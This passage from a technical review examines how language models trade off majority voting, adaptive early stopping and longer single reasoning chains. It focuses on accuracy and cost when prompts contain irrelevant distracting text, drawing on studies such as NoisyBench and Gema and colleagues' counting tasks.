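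Larger votes can still help on problems that leave more room for improvement. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) drew at least 80 answers per problem from each of eleven open-weight models and estimated the accuracy of a vote with no limit on N. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising between 10 and 100 samples. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, a vote over five answers scored about 85%, compared with an estimated 90% for an unlimited vote. No single threshold for diminishing returns suits both this benchmark and Loo's, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it at about 40 samples.

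Voting over very few samples can also lower accuracy. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a vote over three samples roughly tripled the cost while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and by 2.5 points on GPQA. It attributes this to amplified sampling noise. On a question with two possible answers, though, a vote over three lowers expected accuracy only if a single sample is wrong more often than right. The GPQA result could therefore come from questions where the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, or from chance.

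These curves come from prompts without added distractors, and the GSM-IC experiment cannot fill the gap because it tested only one vote size.

### Stopping once the answers agree

A fixed N spends as much on a question that produces ten identical answers as on one that splits the samples evenly. Adaptive methods draw samples one at a time, or in small batches, and stop when one answer has a convincing lead. Komiyama and colleagues' method works as follows:

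1. Set a maximum number of samples (100 in their main test) and a threshold for the strength of evidence.
2. Draw an answer and add it to the counts.
3. Estimate the probability, P, that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. The calculation leaves some probability for answers that have not yet appeared.
4. Convert this into a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the samples support that conclusion. Their approximation is s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers so far.
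5. Stop if the factor reaches the threshold or the samples run out, and return the leading answer. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With their settings, two matching answers and no others give a factor of about 37, and three give about 89. At a threshold of 50, sampling would therefore stop after three identical answers. If a different answer appears, the method needs more samples to reach the threshold.

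With a method that can stop sampling early, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three samples per problem on MATH-500 to match the accuracy of a fixed vote over ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote over 100. Token use fell by less than the number of samples, because the method mostly stops early on easy problems, whose answers tend to be short. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that it cut computation by a factor of two to five.

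Other adaptive methods have produced similar savings. According to Loo, Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) used up to 7.9 times fewer samples while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy, and a 2024 method by Wan and colleagues cut samples by about 70%. But *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that one early-stopping variant did worse than plain voting with two small Qwen3 models on contest mathematics, in all three settings tested. Tests of an adaptive rule should therefore compare it with a fixed vote that uses the same number of tokens, as well as with a larger one.

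*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proves that prior knowledge of how a model's answers are usually distributed reduces the expected number of samples when the required confidence is very high. But if a developer estimates that distribution from clean prompts, the rule may stop sampling too soon after one answer takes an early lead on prompts with distractors. *BARS* (2026) adds the option of refusing to answer, which could help when a distractor scatters the samples so widely that no answer has a clear lead.

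Early stopping saves money but adds some waiting time, because samples drawn one after another take as long as all of them added together, while twenty chains run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Drawing samples in small batches is a compromise. The savings shrink when distractors make the answers vary, because more samples are needed before the stopping rule is met. A developer who estimates the cost on clean prompts may therefore underestimate it for prompts with irrelevant text.

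### When early agreement is a shared error

All of these rules test whether an answer is the model's most common one. If a distractor leads most samples to the same wrong answer, that answer passes.

Bahuguna tested a simple rule of this kind, called an agreement gate, on GPQA-Diamond. It draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64. The results were close to those of always using 64 samples:

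| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the gate | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy with 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy with 32 samples | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Average samples with the gate | 40.4 | 45.6 |

The gate used 63% and 71% as many samples as the fixed 64-sample vote and was no more accurate. Bahuguna also tried 21 other combinations of sample number and threshold, and none was meaningfully better than the fixed vote. The gate was slightly more accurate than a vote over 32 samples but used 26% and 43% more samples. Bahuguna did not compare it with a fixed vote of the same average size, so part of its apparent efficiency may reflect how little accuracy changes between 32 and 64 samples.

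The gate captured little of the accuracy that could be gained by choosing a vote size for each question. Choosing the best size, from one sample to 64, with knowledge of the correct answers would bring accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These ceilings are somewhat too high because the same samples determine both the choice and the score. Allowing for that, Bahuguna estimates the possible gain over a single sample at 10 to 14 points.

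Suppose a clean prompt gives the correct answer with probability 0.9. At least six of eight samples then agree on it 96% of the time, and the gate stops early with the right answer. If a distractor instead gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the gate stops early with that answer just as often. The vote counts have the same distribution in both cases, so no agreement threshold can distinguish them.

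When a weaker distractor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the gate stops early on the wrong answer 32% of the time and on the correct answer 5% of the time. Otherwise it takes the larger vote, which is almost always wrong. Stopping early therefore does little harm here, but someone could mistake quick agreement for a sign of reliability. To test for a shared error, a developer would have to change something other than the number of samples, for example by removing the suspected distractor and checking whether the answer changes.

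### One longer chain instead of many

Majority voting is a form of parallel compute, because no sample depends on another. Sequential compute uses the extra tokens on one chain of reasoning, whose later steps build on earlier ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a way to control the length of that chain. The researchers shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, which makes the model give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker when the model is about to end its reasoning, and can add the word "Wait" to prompt it to continue.

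Sampling more votes doesn't change the probability of each answer, but a longer reasoning chain can. With more reasoning, the model might correct a mistake and disregard the irrelevant passage, or it might start with the right answer and switch to a wrong one.

At the prices above, a single chain of 20,000 tokens costs $0.22, the same as 20 chains of 1,000 tokens with the prompt charged once. If the provider charges for the prompt every time, the 20 short chains cost $0.60. An experiment that gives both methods the same number of output tokens can therefore favour voting when prompts are long. Voting is faster if the short chains run in parallel, because the single chain takes about 20 times as long.

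### Counting questions with distractors

Gema and colleagues directly tested whether longer reasoning helps with irrelevant text. Each prompt names two things, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Before the final question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either statements with numbers and probabilities or pieces of Python code. They made 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

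They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked for a particular amount with phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings instead. In the second, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers with that of all the second shortest, and so on.

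With mathematical distractors, all the models were nearly perfect when they reasoned little or not at all. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, with both methods. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% across the five ranked answers when the prompt had five distractors, but showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. OpenAI's o3 declined only weakly across the ranked answers, although it tended to write less than the other two.

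With Python code as the distractor, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers requested more reasoning. R1's accuracy did not change significantly, and o3's improved.

The models' written reasoning suggests how the decline happens. They often began with the distractors, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and settled on a wrong answer. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which helps on most exam questions, where the details usually matter, but leads to errors when the prompt contains distractors.

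In another version, the irrelevant material made a simple question resemble a famous puzzle. One prompt mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Both R1 and Opus 4 became less accurate on these prompts when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

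Worked examples prevented a related failure. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. With 16 examples in the prompt, it continued to rely mainly on study time at every reasoning budget. Sleep and stress are weak evidence rather than irrelevant text, but the result suggests that a few thousand input tokens of examples can be a better use of compute than more reasoning.

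The researchers also used logic puzzles in which each clue narrows down who lives where or does what. The smaller puzzles contained distracting clues and the largest did not. With a set reasoning budget, o3 improved with more reasoning only on the largest puzzles. Distracting clues could explain that difference, but R1 lost accuracy with more reasoning on puzzles of every size, including the largest, so distraction is not the only reason that longer reasoning can fail.

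### Ranking answers by length and setting a budget

R1's fall from 70% to 30% is a correlation. The model may already be confused, and that confusion could cause both the long chain and the wrong answer, in which case cutting the chain short would not necessarily correct the answer. Setting the budget tests cause and effect better because the researcher chooses the amount of reasoning before the model begins. The test is still imperfect because the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

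The correlation can still help a developer choose among finished answers, even though it doesn't establish the effect of requesting more reasoning. On the counting questions, R1's shorter answers were more likely to be right. A vote that closes after the first few chains finish would favour shorter answers and reduce the waiting time. This approach remains untested, because the length-adjusted votes described earlier had little effect on problems without distractors, and Gema and colleagues did not report votes over their five answers.

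The evidence from NoisyBench is also correlational. Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the two texts were. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens. Distractor length did not explain the extra tokens, because longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest that models spend the extra tokens checking whether a similar passage is relevant.

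They describe this as a case of more reasoning leading to worse performance. But they didn't set a reasoning budget, so a more similar distractor could have lengthened the reasoning and lowered the accuracy without one causing the other. The groups also mix random documents, chat histories and hard negatives, so the kind of distractor probably changes from one group to the next. The effect on cost is clearer. If similar distractors lengthen the reasoning from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the 20 separate calls in the price example cost $0.80 instead of $0.60.

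Another NoisyBench experiment compared the same models with and without an agent workflow, in which the model plans over several steps and uses tools such as search or a calculator. The workflow raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them with every type of distractor. Lee and colleagues explain that a conclusion based on a distractor feeds into later steps, and that the agent then searches again and collects more irrelevant text. This comparison does change the procedure while keeping the questions fixed, but it adds tools as well as steps, so it cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

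### Many short chains against one long chain

Several studies have compared parallel and sequential methods at equal or similar compute, and their results conflict. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used budget forcing on three small models derived from DeepSeek R1. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a vote over several independent chains was up to 22% more accurate than one extended chain.

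This comparison favours voting because it uses a weak form of long reasoning. Adding "Wait" each time a model is about to stop may make it abandon a correct answer, and a model that reasoned for 16,000 tokens without being forced to might use them better. Ghosal and colleagues found that answers became more varied as the forced reasoning continued, which fits this explanation.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their sequential method, each chain builds on previous attempts. With the same token budget, it beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations across five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, with gains of up to 46.7%. Revising an earlier solution gives the model something specific to check, unlike a bare instruction to continue.

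*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also favours sequential compute, on tasks where a model must carry out many steps correctly over several turns. It compared Gemma 3 models using step-by-step reasoning with the same models voting over answers sampled without written reasoning, with enough samples to match the token use. Voting helped slightly but was still far less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. If each step depends on the result of the one before, brief answers can all be wrong because they leave out the intermediate steps.

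Ma and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model could skip most of its reasoning. They started the model's response with a short statement that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to the solution. On olympiad mathematics problems, combining several such answers scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one answer with full reasoning, and cut the waiting time by a factor of nine. Total tokens fell by less, because waiting time depends only on the longest sample.

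The 55.8% comes from votes weighted by the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues report plain majority votes for three smaller sets of problems, with the same cap on each sample whether the model reasoned first or not. When it skipped the reasoning, the model solved one more problem out of 30 on each of two contests, and its score on the third set didn't change. Short answers did at least as well as longer ones under plain voting, but they had no clear advantage.

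These results are compatible if a chain needs a certain number of tokens to complete the task. Splitting a token budget among chains that are too short to finish wastes it, and extending a chain well past a complete solution can waste tokens too. Once a typical chain is long enough to finish, using further tokens to sample more chains for the vote may help more than lengthening each chain, provided that the correct answer is the most common one.

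None of the four comparisons reports a test with added distractors. Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning on distracting prompts but did not compare it with a vote that used the same amount of compute. Shi and colleagues tested a vote but not longer reasoning. For Opus 4 on the counting questions, a brief answer would have been more accurate than extended reasoning and used less compute, and a vote over brief answers would have had almost no errors to correct.

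Results could differ on harder problems, because a short reasoning chain may lack the steps needed to recognise a distractor. A direct test would compare several short chains with one long chain on problems with realistic distractors, at the same total cost including prompt charges. It would also need the same problems without distractors, to show whether either method reduces the accuracy drop or just improves accuracy with and without distractors alike.
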